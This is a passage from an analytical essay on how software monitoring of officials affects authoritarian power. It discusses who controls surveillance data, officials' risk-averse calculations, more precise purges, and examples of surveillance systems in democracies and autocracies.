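The power gained from a monitoring system might go to someone other than the ruler. If subordinates' private knowledge gives them a share of power, a system that collects that knowledge transfers their share to whoever can read, alter or withhold its output. The head of such a system would know which ministers had taken bribes and could decide which ones to report to the ruler. The party was able to investigate its data officials in Guizhou, but those officials ran a provincial agency rather than a system that monitored the national leadership.

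A ruler could set up two competing systems, or replace the operators often. Both precautions restore some of the dependence that the technology was supposed to remove, because the ruler again needs several groups of people who might disagree with him. This limits one-man rule but does little for anyone else, because power that passes from thousands of officials to 50 engineers and a security chief is still more concentrated than before.

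### Cautious officials

Officials who know that software is checking every decision may avoid making decisions where they can. Suppose a county leader can back a new road that would help his career by 10 points. Under light monitoring, there is a 2 percent chance that the project will bring an investigation, which would harm his career by 150 points. His expected gain is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 150 = 6.8, so he builds the road. If closer monitoring raises that chance to 10 percent, his expected gain becomes 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6, so he doesn't build it, even if he is honest, and the county goes without a road.

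The officials in China who now worry about even normal meetings with companies seem to be making this kind of calculation. Their caution should make a closely monitored state less effective, so a ruler who wants growth might relax the monitoring. But it doesn't necessarily restrain the state, because an official who does nothing without orders is also unlikely to resist an order to arrest someone.

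### Would a better-informed ruler be less brutal?

A frightened ruler who can't tell which officials are plotting may purge all of them. If ten of 1,000 officers are disloyal and he knows only which unit of 200 they belong to, he might remove the whole unit. Better information could spare the 190 loyal officers. Feldstein notes that repression with AI involves less physical harassment, and Jennifer Pan told Truex that technology already lets governments target repression much more precisely than before.

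More precise repression is also less risky for a ruler, so he may use it more often. Purging 200 officers weakens the army and alarms those who remain, which gives him reason to hesitate. Removing ten does much less damage. Some of the ten may be planning a coup for selfish reasons, while others may have decided not to obey an order to shoot protesters, and software that detects disloyalty would not distinguish between them. Precision probably reduces the number of victims in any one purge, but the total could still rise if the ruler carries out enough additional purges.

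### Less graft, less restraint

Most disobedience by officials is not heroic. When officials steal from patients and schoolchildren, the ruler and the public both have an interest in stopping them, even if the public can't vote the government out.

The Great Leap Forward famine shows that false reports can do great harm, but also that officials can help people when they are free to act. The provincial officials who hid the famine from Beijing also sold grain back to the hardest-hit villages. Accurate reports might have saved far more lives than these resales did if Mao had acted on them. But if he had rejected the reports, closer monitoring might have stopped the resales.

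Perfect obedience from officials could help or harm the public, depending on which orders they would otherwise obstruct. Suppose they obstruct 100 orders. They obstruct 90 of these for private gain, each time doing the public one unit of harm. The other ten orders would have been disastrous, each doing 20 units of harm. Perfect obedience would spare the public 90 units of harm but cause 200. If only two of the orders were disastrous, it would spare the public 98 units and cause 40. Nobody knows the real proportions, and they depend heavily on who gives the orders. The greatest harm would come under the worst rulers, whom nobody can reliably exclude in advance.

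Some kinds of monitoring offer more benefit and less danger than others. Comparing welfare payments with death registers exposes theft but reveals almost nothing about who might refuse a ruler's order. Tracking officials' calls, movements and friendships adds little to financial records as a way to prevent corruption, but it is well suited to preventing officials from organizing together. Replacing soldiers or police with machines would remove the most restraint on a ruler, and fighting corruption doesn't require it.

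A government may not keep these uses separate. Data on officials' family ties and shareholdings would help inspectors find hidden bribes, but it would also show who could help whom in a plot. A party that already puts loyalty first among its inspectors' duties could, with few changes, use an anti-corruption system to check officials' loyalty.

### The same tools in democracies

Democratic governments can buy or build most of this technology. Carrozza and colleagues think the risk may be greatest in semi-democratic countries, where governments can now buy surveillance systems that China took decades to develop.

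Four of the six systems that Sania and colleagues compared came from democracies. The features that made abuse easier appeared in democracies and autocracies alike, but the outcomes sometimes differed. Amsterdam tested software for detecting welfare fraud, found that it was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens, and dismantled it after a series of audits. Moscow introduced face recognition in its metro for paying fares, and by 2022 it had led to 141 residents being detained over protests. Russia's law on biometric data exempts security and law enforcement agencies.

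These systems were not built to monitor officials, so the comparison is only partial. In a democracy, a civil servant wrongly accused by software can usually turn to a union, a newspaper or a court that the government doesn't control. In China, the party runs the inspections and also controls the courts. Legislatures and independent auditors in a democracy can also demand to see how a leader uses a monitoring system, so people outside the executive can scrutinize the leader as well as the subordinates.

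Those checks are weakest in the armed forces and security services. Sania and colleagues found that centralized systems run by security and military institutions often escape formal oversight, whatever the type of government. Soldiers and police are also the people whose refusal matters most when a leader tries to stay in power illegally.
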